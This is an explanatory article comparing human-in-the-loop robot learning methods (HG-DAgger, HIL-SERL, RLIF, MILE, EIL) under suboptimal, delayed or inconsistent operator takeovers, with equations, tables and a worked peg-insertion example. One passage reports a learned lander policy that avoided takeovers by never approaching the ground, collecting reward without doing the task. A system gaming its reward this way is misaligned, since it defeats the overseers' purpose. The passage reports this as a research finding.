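# Robot learning methods that tolerate noisy or suboptimal human interventions

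## What do robot learning methods usually assume about the person correcting them?

Human-in-the-loop robot learning trains a robot on the job while a person supervises. The robot attempts a task, such as plugging in a cable, using a policy, a learned rule that maps its observations to actions. The supervisor, called the operator, can take control with a 3D mouse or similar device when the attempt goes wrong. This period of human control is called a takeover (many papers write "intervention"), and the operator's actions during it are called the correction. The operator then hands control back to the policy, and a training program updates the policy from the recorded data. If training works, takeovers become rarer and eventually stop.

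Robots that explore entirely alone need a lot of time and can damage themselves or their surroundings. Those that only copy prerecorded demonstrations tend to fail once a small error puts them in a situation the demonstrations didn't cover. A human operator can help at that point. But people react late, hesitate, steer clumsily and do different things in the same situation. How much harm this does depends on how the learning method uses the correction.

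### A rescued peg insertion

In an invented example, a robot arm has to push a peg into a hole, and its policy chooses a new action ten times a second. The robot does well from steps 1 to 39, bringing the peg close to the hole, but drifts sideways from steps 40 to 54. The operator takes over at step 55, after a reaction delay of 1.5 seconds from the start of the drift. The operator hesitates through step 61 while getting a feel for the arm, then steers the peg in by a detour. The peg seats at step 90, nine seconds after the start.

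In this episode, steps 40 to 54 are the pre-takeover segment, the robot's own actions just before the takeover, which probably contain the error. Steps 55 to 61 are the adaptation segment, in which the operator is in control but not yet helping much. Such a segment is fairly realistic. *ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, is based on the premise that takeover recordings are mixed in quality.

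Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error, has a standard vocabulary for all this. The state $s$ is the situation at one step (in practice, camera images plus readings of the arm's position, speed and contact forces). The action $a$ is the movement command at that step, and the reward $r$ is a number that scores it. In the peg episode the reward is 1 at step 90, when the peg seats, and 0 at every other step. A discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, shrinks rewards that come later: with $\gamma = 0.97$, a success 50 steps away counts for $0.97^{50}$, or about 0.22, now. From these pieces comes the Q-value, which Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, define in the usual way. Written out term by term, it is

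$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^{2} r_2+\cdots\,\big]$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for action $a$, $r_1$ is the reward one step later, and so on, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over possible outcomes. The Q-value is the total discounted reward expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy $\pi$. A critic is a neural network that estimates Q-values.

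### Cloning the corrections

The simplest way to use a correction is to copy it. Behaviour cloning does this through supervised learning, without using a reward. It trains a policy to make each recorded action likely in the state where it was recorded, typically by minimising $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over all recorded state-action pairs.

A policy cloned only from demonstrations makes larger errors once it deviates a little, because it meets states that no demonstration covers. DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, addresses this by running the learner's own policy and asking an expert for the right action in the states it visits. This slows the growth of error with episode length from quadratic to linear. But *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) points out that an expert whose commands take effect only some of the time, or never, gets poor feedback from the machine. The controls seem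 to lag, so the expert overcorrects or adapts, and the recorded actions get worse.

Their alternative, human-gated DAgger, gives the operator the switch. The policy runs until the operator judges that it has entered an unsafe state. The operator then has sole control until deciding to hand back. In training round $i$ the program stores only

$$\mathcal{D}_i=\{(o_t,a_t^{H}) : \text{the operator is in control at step } t\}$$

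where $o_t$ is the robot's observation and $a_t^{H}$ the operator's action. It adds these pairs to the starting demonstrations and everything collected in earlier rounds, and clones the lot.

Kelly and colleagues tried this on a car that had to weave between stationary vehicles. They first cloned 10,000 recorded actions, then ran five rounds that each added at most 2,000 more. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the resulting policy had no collisions and never left the road. Plain cloning had one collision and left the road six times, and DAgger had one collision and left the road once. The team warns that so little driving limits the statistical significance of these results.

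HG-DAgger assumes that a person with uninterrupted control supplies good actions, which Kelly and colleagues give as their motivation. It also assumes that the expert can quickly spot and react to danger, and they note in a footnote that the method does not suit settings where this is not the case. Both assumptions may hold for an attentive driver on a quiet road, but neither holds in the peg episode. HG-DAgger would store 36 pairs from that episode, from steps 55 to 90, and seven of them, nearly a fifth, show a person hesitating. Those seven count as much as any other pairs, so the policy learns to hesitate beside the hole and then go the long way round. It does not learn what it should have done at step 40, because nobody supplied an action there.

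### Putting the corrections in a replay buffer

HIL-SERL, a Berkeley system described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), keeps the same division of labour between robot and operator but replaces copying with reinforcement learning. The operator first records about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure to train a classifier, which gives a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. The operator also records 20 to 30 demonstrations.

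During training, two replay buffers store past transitions. A transition is one step, recorded as the state, action, reward and next state. The reinforcement learning buffer receives every online transition. The demonstration buffer starts with the recorded demonstrations and also receives every step the operator controls. The learner draws half of each training batch from each buffer.

The learning algorithm is off-policy, meaning that it can use actions which the current policy did not choose. For each transition in the batch, it moves the critic's estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

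$$y=r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'),\qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')$$

in which $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is an action drawn from the current policy. It then changes the policy to favour actions with high estimated Q-values, with a small bonus for keeping some randomness. At no point does it tell the policy to match the operator.

The peg episode uses the settings of a HIL-SERL task in which a robot inserts a memory card into a motherboard. It runs at ten steps a second for at most 100 steps, with a discount factor of 0.97. The table shows what each method would take from the episode, and the last column gives the discounted reward that actually followed each step.

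| Steps | What happens | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | Discounted reward that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–39 | Robot approaches well | Ignores | One buffer | 0.07 to 0.21 |
| 40–54 | Robot drifts | Ignores | One buffer | 0.22 to 0.33 |
| 55–61 | Operator hesitates | Copies | Both buffers | 0.34 to 0.41 |
| 62–90 | Operator inserts by a detour | Copies | Both buffers | 0.43 to 1 |

Storing the takeover in both buffers can give it much more weight in training. If the demonstration buffer held 4,000 transitions and the other 32,000, training would sample each step of the takeover nine times as often as each of the robot's own steps.

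Because HIL-SERL discounts future reward, it can learn to avoid the detour. If the robot had gone straight in from step 40 and seated the peg at step 65, its action at step 40 would have been worth $0.97^{25}$, or about 0.47, instead of the 0.22 from the actual episode. Once exploration finds the direct route, the critic can rate it higher and the policy can shift towards it, whereas cloning cannot compare the two routes.

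The table also shows that the discounted reward rises steadily through the drift, because the drifting steps are closer to the eventual success than the good steps before them. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that plain replay therefore passes credit for the success back through the robot's mistakes, which makes the policy drift more. The target above offers some protection, because at step 54 it uses the policy's own next action, and the correct value is low if the policy would have failed from there. But early in training, the operator's rescue may be the critic's only evidence about that state, and a neural network readily extends a high estimate to similar actions. Luo and colleagues, who met the same problem with HIL-SERL, tell operators in their training instructions to avoid repeatedly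 giving long takeovers that end in success, because these inflate the critic's estimates and can make training unstable.

HIL-SERL assumes much less than HG-DAgger about how well the operator steers. The operator must still reach the goal often enough for the sparse reward to appear, give short, specific corrections, and otherwise leave the robot alone. The method also needs enough robot time for the critic to become accurate.

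### How the two compare on real robots

In the original HIL-SERL results, reinforcement learning appears to clearly outperform imitation learning. HIL-SERL's policies succeeded in every evaluation trial, on tasks from seating a memory card to fitting a timing belt, mostly after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. The imitation baselines averaged a 49.7% success rate and took 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 for HIL-SERL. For most tasks, the baseline was HG-DAgger with a matching number of episodes and takeovers. For two fast, dynamic tasks where takeovers made little sense, it was plain behavior cloning.

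Later comparisons often reach the opposite result. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL on a set of tasks that included hanging a decorative knot on a small hook. HG-DAgger was ahead in the first ten minutes, which surprised the team. Its success rate on the knot task later fell to 40% as more poor corrections entered the data, as one would expect from a method that copies them. In 15 final trials on that task, HG-DAgger still succeeded 53% of the time, while HIL-SERL never succeeded.

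Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a wider gap in *ReF-HIL*, where they gave both methods the same 20 demonstrations and update schedule. HG-DAgger succeeded in 86.7% of attempts at pushing a T-shaped block into place, 76.7% at unscrewing a cap and 38.3% at assembling gears. HIL-SERL scored 16.7%, 1.7% and 6.7% on the same tasks. Neither method got above 5% on plug insertion or cable routing.

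The same method can score 100% in one laboratory and close to zero in another, probably in part because the size of the search differs. Zhao and colleagues let objects move by up to 30 cm along each axis and did not constrain rotation; by their account, the range in earlier work was under 10 cm. Unlike a cloning method, a reinforcement learner has to explore that extra space before its critic is useful. Training time also matters, but more of it is not always enough. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, HIL-SERL reached 85% on a simple pressing task but only 10% on an assembly task after more than 140 minutes.

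The exact numbers warrant some caution, because in all four papers the team presenting a new method also ran the competing methods. The error margins in the *ReF-HIL* comparison cover repeated tests of trained policies, not repeated training, so an unlucky training run could account for some of the difference. Still, the pattern fits the way the two methods work. Cloning learns fast, then stalls at roughly the operator's level or below it. Plain replay can do better than the operator but may need an impractical amount of robot time, partly because it leaves useful information unused. Luo and colleagues note in the *ReF-HIL* paper that treating corrections only as replay data makes no explicit use of the operator's judgement, shown by taking over, that the robot should stop what it was doing.

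### Four faults in human help

"Imperfect" covers several different things here, and a method that copes with one kind of fault may be helpless against another.

A poor action, also called a suboptimal correction, is one that reaches the goal more slowly or less reliably than the best available action. The detour is an example. Poor actions are common even among people who know the equipment. In a *Q-OIL* (2026) study with eight participants, the operator's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections. HG-DAgger copies poor actions. HIL-SERL can eventually find a better action, but until then the poor one makes up a large share of its training batches.

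An operator who takes over late may steer well, but only after the damage has begun. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models the delay as a threshold on accumulated error. A focused operator has a low threshold and reacts promptly, while a distracted one reacts only to critical errors or not at all. The RLIF paper gives the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. Braking may be the best action left at that moment, but the car should learn to avoid the situation rather than to slam on its brakes. Likewise, the data from the peg episode contain an example of recovering from a large drift but none of stopping a small one. Late takeovers can also lead to poor actions, because recovery gets harder the longer the operator waits.

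Apart from taking over too late, the usual timing mistake is to step in when the robot would have coped. Zhao and colleagues found that taking over at every minor mistake made training less efficient and the policy too dependent on help, and they wrote a standard procedure telling their operators when to act. Their results therefore come from people following a protocol, which an ordinary workplace may not have. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) reports that novices differed significantly from both intermediate and experienced operators in when they took over. In HG-DAgger, a needless takeover adds human actions to copy in states where the robot's own action was fine. HIL-SERL does not use the timing of a takeover as a training signal, so it mainly loses the chance to observe where the robot's own action would have led.

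Finally, people's corrections can be inconsistent in both timing and steering, which is visible only when corrections are compared. In *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), two operators watched the same failure videos five times each and marked takeover points. Over half of their marks differed by more than a third of a second. For steering, Zhao and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to 20 demonstrations of the knot task. The operators' actions agreed closely when picking up the knot but varied more where the task demanded precision.

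Such variation between corrections can harm a cloned policy more than any single correction would. Suppose the operator steers left around an obstruction in half of the peg episodes and right in the other half, and both routes work. A policy that outputs a single average movement, as many simple cloned policies do, will head straight for the obstruction. A critic can in principle rate the two routes separately and let the policy settle on one, provided its estimates are accurate in the tight space around the hole, where the corrections also vary most.

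## Can the moment of a takeover teach the robot when the correction itself is poor?

In the peg episode, the operator steered badly but was right to step in. Neither HG-DAgger nor HIL-SERL learns from that judgement. RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback) uses the decision to take over as its only reward signal and does not train the policy to copy the correction. Luo and colleagues designed it this way because they observed that, for many problems, noticing a mistake is easier than correcting it well.

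### How RLIF turns takeovers into a reward

RLIF stores every transition, whoever was in control, and gives it the reward

$$r_t=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the operator takes over at step } t+1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The operator's steps get a reward of 0, and so does the step that completes the task. An off-policy learner then searches for the policy with the highest discounted total reward, which is the one that needs the fewest takeovers. Luo and colleagues used RLPD, an existing algorithm that trains several critics at once and can make several updates for every step the robot takes. They changed only the rewards in its data. A few demonstrations, also labelled 0, can fill the buffer at the start.

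In the peg episode, only step 54 gets a penalty. With the same discount factor as before, 0.97, the labels and their consequences look like this:

| Steps | What happens | RLIF's reward | Discounted penalty that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–39 | Robot approaches well | 0 | −0.20 to −0.63 |
| 40–53 | Robot drifts | 0 | −0.65 to −0.97 |
| 54 | Last step of the drift | −1 | −1 |
| 55–90 | Operator hesitates, then inserts by a detour | 0 | 0 |

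The critic first learns that the action at step 54 is worth about −1. When training next samples step 53, the target is the reward of 0 plus 0.97 times the value of the action the policy would take at step 54. If the policy would still drift there, the target for step 53 is about −0.97. Repeated updates carry the penalty back to step 40, where the drift began. If the robot went straight from a similar position in other episodes and nobody took over, the critic rates going straight above drifting, and the policy shifts toward going straight.

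Unlike HIL-SERL's reward, this one produces lower targets for the drifting steps than for the good approach before them, because the drifting steps are closer to the takeover. The targets for the good approach also fall at first, but they rise towards 0 again once the policy stops drifting at step 40.

The operator's clumsiness does little direct harm here. The seven hesitant steps and the detour enter the buffer as examples of what can happen, but the policy is not trained to reproduce them. However, this reward does not favour a quick insertion over a slow one, or even an insertion over hovering beside the hole. The robot learns to insert the peg only if the operator takes over when it hovers.

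### An operator with better judgement than steering

To test this at scale, Luo and colleagues wrote a simulated operator, a program that stands in for a person. It has one policy for steering and a separate reference value function, $Q^{\text{ref}}$, for judging. If $a^{\text{op}}$ is the action the operator would take in state $s$ and $a^{\text{rob}}$ is the robot's, the operator takes over with probability

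$$P(\text{takeover}\mid s)=\begin{cases}\beta & \text{if } Q^{\text{ref}}(s,a^{\text{op}})>Q^{\text{ref}}(s,a^{\text{rob}})+\delta\\ 1-\beta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The margin $\delta$ sets how much worse the robot's action must be before the operator reacts, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the operator follows the rule. Suppose the operator's clumsy move is worth 0.40 by the reference values, the robot's drift 0.22, and the margin is 0.1. With $\beta=0.95$ the operator takes over 95% of the time. If the robot's action were worth 0.35, the same operator would stay out 95% of the time. (In practice the team found a relative margin more effective, comparing the robot's action with 97% of the value of the operator's.)

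This operator makes random mistakes, with a 5% chance of interrupting even a good policy at every step, but it has no reaction delay. In the peg episode, it would probably have stepped in within a step or two of the first bad action instead of 15 steps later.

### The guarantee beside DAgger's

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how far RLIF's policy can fall short of the best one. Let $V^{*}$, $V^{\text{ref}}$ and $V^{\text{op}}$ be the expected discounted task reward of the best policy, the reference policy behind the operator's judgement, and the operator's own steering. The robot never sees this task reward. The two bounds are

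$$V^{*}-V^{\text{RLIF}}\le \min\{V^{*}-V^{\text{ref}},\;V^{*}-V^{\text{op}}\}+\frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

$$V^{*}-V^{\text{DAgger}}\le V^{*}-V^{\text{op}}+\frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

For DAgger, $\epsilon$ is how often the learned policy's action differs from the operator's. For RLIF, it is the larger of two such rates, one measured against the operator and one against the reference policy.

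As long as $\beta$ is above one half, a step that gives the operator grounds to take over receives a larger penalty on average than one that doesn't. A policy that minimizes these penalties therefore stays within $\delta$ of the reference policy's action value in every state. Each disagreement loses at most $\delta$, and adding the losses over all future steps gives $\delta\epsilon(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots)$, which is the last term of the bound.

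Suppose the best policy has a value of 0.50, the reference policy 0.45 and the operator's steering 0.25. If $\delta=0.01$, $\epsilon=0.3$ for both methods and $\gamma=0.97$, the last term is 0.10. RLIF's shortfall is then at most 0.15, and DAgger's at most 0.35.

The bounds don't establish Luo and colleagues' conclusion that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger under their assumptions. They only limit each method's loss, and a method with a higher bound can still lose less on a given task. In the example, DAgger might fall short by 0.05 and RLIF by 0.15 without contradicting either bound. The team adds a two-action example meant to show that the bounds are tight, but it is only one constructed case. RLIF's $\epsilon$ can also be larger than DAgger's, in which case even which method has the higher bound is uncertain.

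The assumptions are also fairly demanding. The learner has to find an optimal policy for the takeover reward, and the operator's own steering must never warrant a takeover. In the proof, unlike in the simulation rule, the operator also steps in when the robot's action falls more than $\delta$ short of the reference policy's choice. An operator whose steering passes that test everywhere cannot be much worse than the reference policy, so the theorem fits a slightly clumsy operator with good judgement better than a very poor one.

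### Results by operator quality

Luo and colleagues trained simulated operators of different skill, some of them very poor, on three tasks: a robotic hand turning a pen to a target position, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. Training ran for 100 rounds of five episodes each. Scores for the pen are success rates, and the other two are scaled so that a reference expert gets 100.

| Task | Operator's own level | RLIF | HG-DAgger | RLIF, random takeovers | Cloning, no corrections |
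|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90% | 88 | 73 | 43 | 54 |
| Pen | 40% | 81 | 60 | 34 | 54 |
| Pen | 10% | 64 | 29 | 28 | 54 |
| Walker | 110% | 109 | 54 | 107 | 44 |
| Walker | 70% | 100 | 45 | 76 | 44 |
| Walker | 20% | 103 | 12 | 19 | 44 |
| Hopper | 110% | 109 | 80 | 94 | 65 |
| Hopper | 40% | 108 | 41 | 104 | 65 |
| Hopper | 15% | 108 | 25 | 75 | 65 |

RLIF's lead over HG-DAgger grows as the operator gets worse. With a 10% operator on the pen task, RLIF scored 64 and HG-DAgger 29. With a 15% operator on Hopper, RLIF scored 108 and HG-DAgger 25. With the weakest operators, HG-DAgger, which copies the corrections, did worse on every task than cloning with no corrections.

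Not all of RLIF's lead can be credited to the way it learns, though, because the main comparison changes both the learner and the takeover rule. HG-DAgger's simulated operator took over whenever its action differed from the robot's by more than a threshold, and only RLIF's operator consulted the reference values. A fairer test gives both methods random takeovers, whose timing carries no information about mistakes. RLIF had no advantage in that test on the pen and walker tasks. Averaged over operator levels, it scored 35 on the pen and 67 on the walker, while HG-DAgger scored 38 and 67.

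On Hopper it still led, averaging 91 to HG-DAgger's 51. Something other than timing must explain much of the result there, most likely the starting data, because the buffer began with 50 expert demonstrations for the pen and Hopper and ten for the walker. The score of 108 with a 15% operator therefore did not come from the timing of the takeovers alone.

RLIF tolerates poor steering well but poor judgement much less, as the team found when it also degraded the operator's judgement. On the walker task with a 20% operator, RLIF scored 103 when the reference values came from a 110% expert's data, 67 with a 60% expert's data and 34 with a 10% expert's data. The lowest score still beats HG-DAgger's 12 but is below plain cloning's 44.

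In the real-robot tests, an arm had to use camera images to fit a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, while a person supervised with a 3D mouse. Touching the mouse started a takeover, and the program penalised the step before it. Starting from five deliberately mediocre demonstrations, RLIF reached 100% success in six rounds, which took about 20 minutes including resets. On a second task, hooking a folded cloth and pulling it open, it reached 95% in seven rounds. Each success rate was measured over 20 trials. A reward for the cloth task would have been hard to program, and RLIF did not need one.

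These are good results for so little training, and they show that a real person's timing can be informative enough. But they come from one skilled operator and attempts of at most five seconds, in which a stalled robot is easy to notice. The operator was also given the broad instruction to take over whenever the policy seemed to be doing badly, which would include hovering beside the hole.

### Learning from the decision not to step in

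RLIF learns most from the few steps just before takeovers. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) argue that the other steps matter too, because an operator who could have stepped in and didn't was presumably satisfied. Their method models how people decide to take over, then looks for the policy that best explains all of the operator's decisions.

In the model, the operator cannot see the robot's next action in advance. They have an expectation of what the robot will do, a mental model $\hat\pi$, and compare it with what they would do themselves. If the operator's intended action is $a$, the probability of a takeover is

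$$P(\text{takeover}\mid a,s)=\Phi\big(Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi}[Q(s,a')]-c\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Statisticians call this a probit model. The constant $c$ stands for the effort of taking over: the more effort it takes, the worse the robot's expected action has to be.

MILE has no critic to supply the Q-values. It assumes instead that the operator is a noisy expert who picks actions with probability proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$. Under that assumption, the difference between two Q-values equals the difference between the logarithms of the two actions' probabilities under the operator's policy $\pi_h$. Substituting this, and averaging over the actions the operator might intend, gives

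$$P(\text{takeover}\mid s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_h}\Big[\Phi\big(\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi}[\ln\pi_h(a\mid s)-\ln\pi_h(a'\mid s)]-c\big)\Big]$$

Two neural networks fill in the unknowns. The robot's policy $\pi_\theta$ takes the place of $\pi_h$, and a second network plays the mental model. Training adjusts both to minimise

$$J=\lambda J_1+(1-\lambda)J_2,\qquad \lambda=0.5$$

$$J_1=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\big[\nu_i\ln p_i+(1-\nu_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]$$

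Here $\nu_i$ is 1 if the operator was in control at step $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is the model's predicted probability of a takeover. $J_2$ is the standard behavior cloning loss on the operator's actions.

When the operator does not take over, training moves the policy towards the action the robot was expected to take. For example, suppose $c=1$ and the current policy gives the operator's likely action a log-probability 3 higher than that of the robot's expected action. The model then predicts a takeover with probability $\Phi(2)$, or 98%. If the operator does nothing, that step adds 3.8 to the sum used to compute $J_1$. If the policy had rated the two actions equally likely, the predicted probability would have been 16% and the step would have added only 0.17.

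In the peg episode, MILE would count the operator's silence as approval both during the good approach in steps 1 to 39 and during the 15 steps of drift from step 40 to step 54. RLIF can handle the drift better because its critic can propagate a penalty back to those steps. MILE also copies the correction, including the hesitation, through $J_2$. It makes better use of an operator's timing than HG-DAgger, but it still depends on the operator steering reasonably well.

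### What MILE achieved

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE on four simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft, opening a drawer, inserting a peg and pressing a button. With 15 episodes of supervised practice, MILE came first on the drawer and button tasks. It tied for first with HG-DAgger and two weighted cloning methods on the landing task, and with RLIF on peg insertion. In a second test, on the drawer and peg tasks, they retrained after every episode. MILE matched the simulated operator's own success rate within ten episodes and then passed it, while the other methods mostly fell short. On the drawer task, MILE beat RLIF even when RLIF started with five expert demonstrations.

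The comparison favours MILE in two ways. First, MILE's own takeover model determined when the simulated operators stepped in, so MILE was fitting data that its equations had generated. Second, 15 or 20 episodes is very little for a reinforcement learner such as RLIF, whose simulated results came from 500. Korkmaz and Bıyık themselves suggest that too few samples may explain RLIF's unreliable scores. MILE also needs tuning, since $c$ ranged from 3 to 150 across the tasks and the width of the normal curve also varied.

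The evidence from people is more persuasive. One person supervised a real robot arm as it tried to drop an octagonal block through a matching hole, with three attempts per round. The starting policy, cloned from 120 demonstrations, could not do the task. After four rounds, or 12 supervised attempts, MILE succeeded 80% of the time, while HG-DAgger and the two weighted cloning methods struggled to improve. The team did not run RLIF on the real arm.

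Ten further participants then supervised the same task without instructions on how often to step in. They were in control roughly 30 to 40% of the time. MILE's model predicted their takeovers better than both a rule that always predicts no takeover and an ordinary neural network trained on earlier rounds. This supports the idea that people's timing has a structure worth modelling, although the participants were all between 20 and 28 and had just watched three demonstrations of what the robot could do.

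### When avoiding takeovers is not enough

Both methods replace one assumption about the operator with another. The corrections no longer have to be excellent (for RLIF they can be terrible), but the choice of when to step in has to carry enough information about the task. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, work out what "enough" means. They consider all the policies that trigger as few takeovers as possible, and ask how much the true task reward varies among them:

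$$\text{ambiguity}=\sup_{\pi,\pi'\in\Pi_{\min}}\big[V(\pi)-V(\pi')\big]$$

If an operator steps in at every departure from the best action, only the best policy is left in $\Pi_{\min}$ and the ambiguity is zero. But if the operator objects to just one bad action in one state, nearly every policy qualifies, including useless ones. Pronovost and colleagues prove that, as RLIF's preference for randomness becomes very weak, it selects the most random policy that avoids takeovers, whether or not that policy does the task.

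In their lunar lander example, a simulated supervisor stops the craft when it descends too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid these stops by staying away from the ground, so it earned the full reward without ever landing.

Random errors in timing do less harm than one might expect. If an operator misses a fraction $p$ of the times they should step in, the average penalty shrinks from $-1$ to $-(1-p)$, but bad actions still score below good ones. In the lander experiments, RLIF's success rate was 66% with no misses and 56% with 60% missed, a difference well within the error margins. It fell to 20% with 99% missed. Reaction delay did more harm, cutting success from 62% to 1% when every stop came 32 steps late.

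Pronovost and colleagues' remedy, RIFT, penalizes the robot for straying from a prior policy, such as one cloned from demonstrations. Among the policies that avoid takeovers, the robot then prefers those that resemble its earlier attempts at the task. RIFT landed successfully about 99% of the time at every delay they tried. But it depends on a prior that contains some knowledge of the task. A prior trained only to avoid takeovers succeeded nearly 50% of the time, and RIFT barely changed that rate. The experiments also involved no people and ran for 2.5 million steps, which would take a robot acting ten times a second almost three days.

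Another remedy is to restore the task reward. Zhang and colleagues compared RLIF with and without a reward for success on a simulated cabinet-opening task. The two versions did about equally well for 3,000 steps. Then the version without the reward rapidly got worse, because it was learning mainly to avoid takeovers. However, adding the reward means someone has to build a success detector, and not needing one is part of RLIF's appeal.

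With the success reward in place, though, Zhang and colleagues' results support using the operator's timing. On a task of pushing three boxes to their targets, their method beat RLIF by 44% and HIL-SERL, which gets no signal from takeovers, by 67%. People chose when to step in, while trained policies supplied the corrections, so human timing apparently helped. On a real USB insertion task, RLIF did poorly even with the success reward. Zhang and colleagues think the operators stepped in late or at the wrong moments because they couldn't see the connector well, and the task left little room for error.

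Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge a different limitation in MILE, whose model uses only the current state, whereas a person may wait to see whether the robot recovers. The model also assumes that the operator knows fairly accurately what the robot is about to do. In the *Q-OIL* data, people likewise tended to step in after progress had stalled, not in response to a single bad action. When four people in that study supervised simulated robots, both RLIF and HIL-SERL failed to learn within the interaction budget, so RLIF's failure may be due as much to too little practice as to the timing of the interventions.

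## What happens when the operator takes over too late?

Reaction delay can spoil the training data even when the operator steers perfectly. In the peg episode, the data include a recovery from a large drift but no example of stopping a small one.

Delay also makes it harder to work out what went wrong. An operator who takes over within a step or two is probably objecting to the robot's last action. After 15 steps of drift, the cause could be any of those steps or an earlier one that seemed sound.

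In one simulated test, a robot performed worse the later the takeovers came, even though the corrections themselves were good. For *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek used Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, with a trained expert policy supplying the corrections. From datasets of equal size, HG-DAgger earned an average reward of 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones. Episodes also ended early about three times as often with long delays as with short ones. Late takeovers might help by showing the robot how to escape from a wider range of trouble, but any such gain was too small to make up for the loss.

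### Marking the steps before a takeover as bad

*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example that helps explain the loss. A robot can go left or right at the start. Going right is safe, while going left always forces the operator to step in and demonstrate the way out. The robot makes this first choice alone, so HG-DAgger has no data on it. A policy that goes left and then copies the rescue perfectly makes no errors by HG-DAgger's measure, yet it needs rescuing in every episode.

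*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) introduced a remedy, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which also uses the steps before the takeover. EIL assumes that the operator leaves the robot alone while its behaviour is good enough and takes over as soon as it isn't. It therefore labels a fixed number of steps just before each takeover as bad and all earlier ones as good enough.

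From these labels EIL learns a cost $c(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the robot always picks the action with the lowest cost. This cost is not a Q-value, since it involves no reward and does not add up future steps. It only has to satisfy three conditions:

$$\begin{aligned}
c(s,a)&\le B &&\text{for good-enough steps}\\
c(s,a)&> B &&\text{for bad steps}\\
c(s,a)&< c(s,a') &&\text{for the operator's action } a \text{ and every other action } a'
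\end{aligned}$$

Training penalises each violation in proportion to its size:

$$\ell=\sum_{\text{good}}\max(0,\,c-B)+\sum_{\text{bad}}\max(0,\,B-c)+\lambda\sum_{\text{operator}}\sum_{a'}\max\big(0,\,c(s,a)-c(s,a')\big)$$

Spencer and colleagues set the threshold $B$ to 0 and the weight $\lambda$ to 1. If the network gives a bad step a cost of −0.3, that step adds 0.3 to the loss. Once the cost reaches 0, the step adds nothing. Removing the first two sums leaves roughly HG-DAgger.

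The result depends heavily on the length of the window, as the drift in the peg episode (steps 40 to 54) shows:

| Window | Steps labelled bad | Drifting steps labelled good | Sound steps labelled bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 50–54 | 10 | 0 |
| 15 steps | 40–54 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 steps | 25–54 | 0 | 15 |

With a 5-step window, EIL learns that the first second of drifting is acceptable, while with a 30-step window it learns to avoid part of the approach that was fine. The 15-step window is right here, but it would be too long for an operator who reacted in half a second.

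Spencer and colleagues used 15 steps for a one-tenth-scale car because its controller plans 15 steps ahead, about three metres. By the time the car gets into trouble, it has usually been heading there for that long. The number wasn't meant to match the operator's reaction delay, which they considered much shorter. EIL can also label the beginning of a takeover as bad, which would suit the hesitation in steps 55 to 61, although they found this unnecessary with a skilled driver.

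When a person supervised the real car on a sharp right turn, EIL needed 311 steps of human control before it reliably avoided collisions. HG-DAgger needed 223, but its final policy weaved from side to side. Its steering was 61% jerkier than EIL's, probably because most of its data showed abrupt recoveries. Plain cloning still had collisions after 1,680 steps. In this test, learning from the steps before a takeover made the policy smoother but did not make it safe sooner.

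The driver in that test had instructions to take over as consistently as possible. Spencer and colleagues studied inconsistent interventions in a simulated racing game, where the program standing in for the operator often scored similar-looking states very differently. EIL and HG-DAgger learned fastest at first but then stopped improving, because some bad states were labeled good and vice versa.

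Real people's delays vary enough to cause the same trouble. For one of the two operators in the video study by Zhang and colleagues, 39% of the takeover points differed by 20 to 50 frames between one viewing and the next, and 13% differed by more than 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds. At the peg robot's ten steps a second, 3.3 seconds is 33 steps, over twice the length of the whole drift, so no fixed window would fit even this one operator.

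### Asking operators how late they were

Zhu, Meger and Dudek's method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), replaces the fixed window with a rough estimate of each delay. It assumes that the operator keeps an informal tally of the robot's recent errors and takes over when the tally gets too high. If $c^{*}(s_i,a_i)$ is the true cost of the robot's action at step $i$, the operator takes over at step $t$ when

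$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t}c^{*}(s_i,a_i)>\alpha$$

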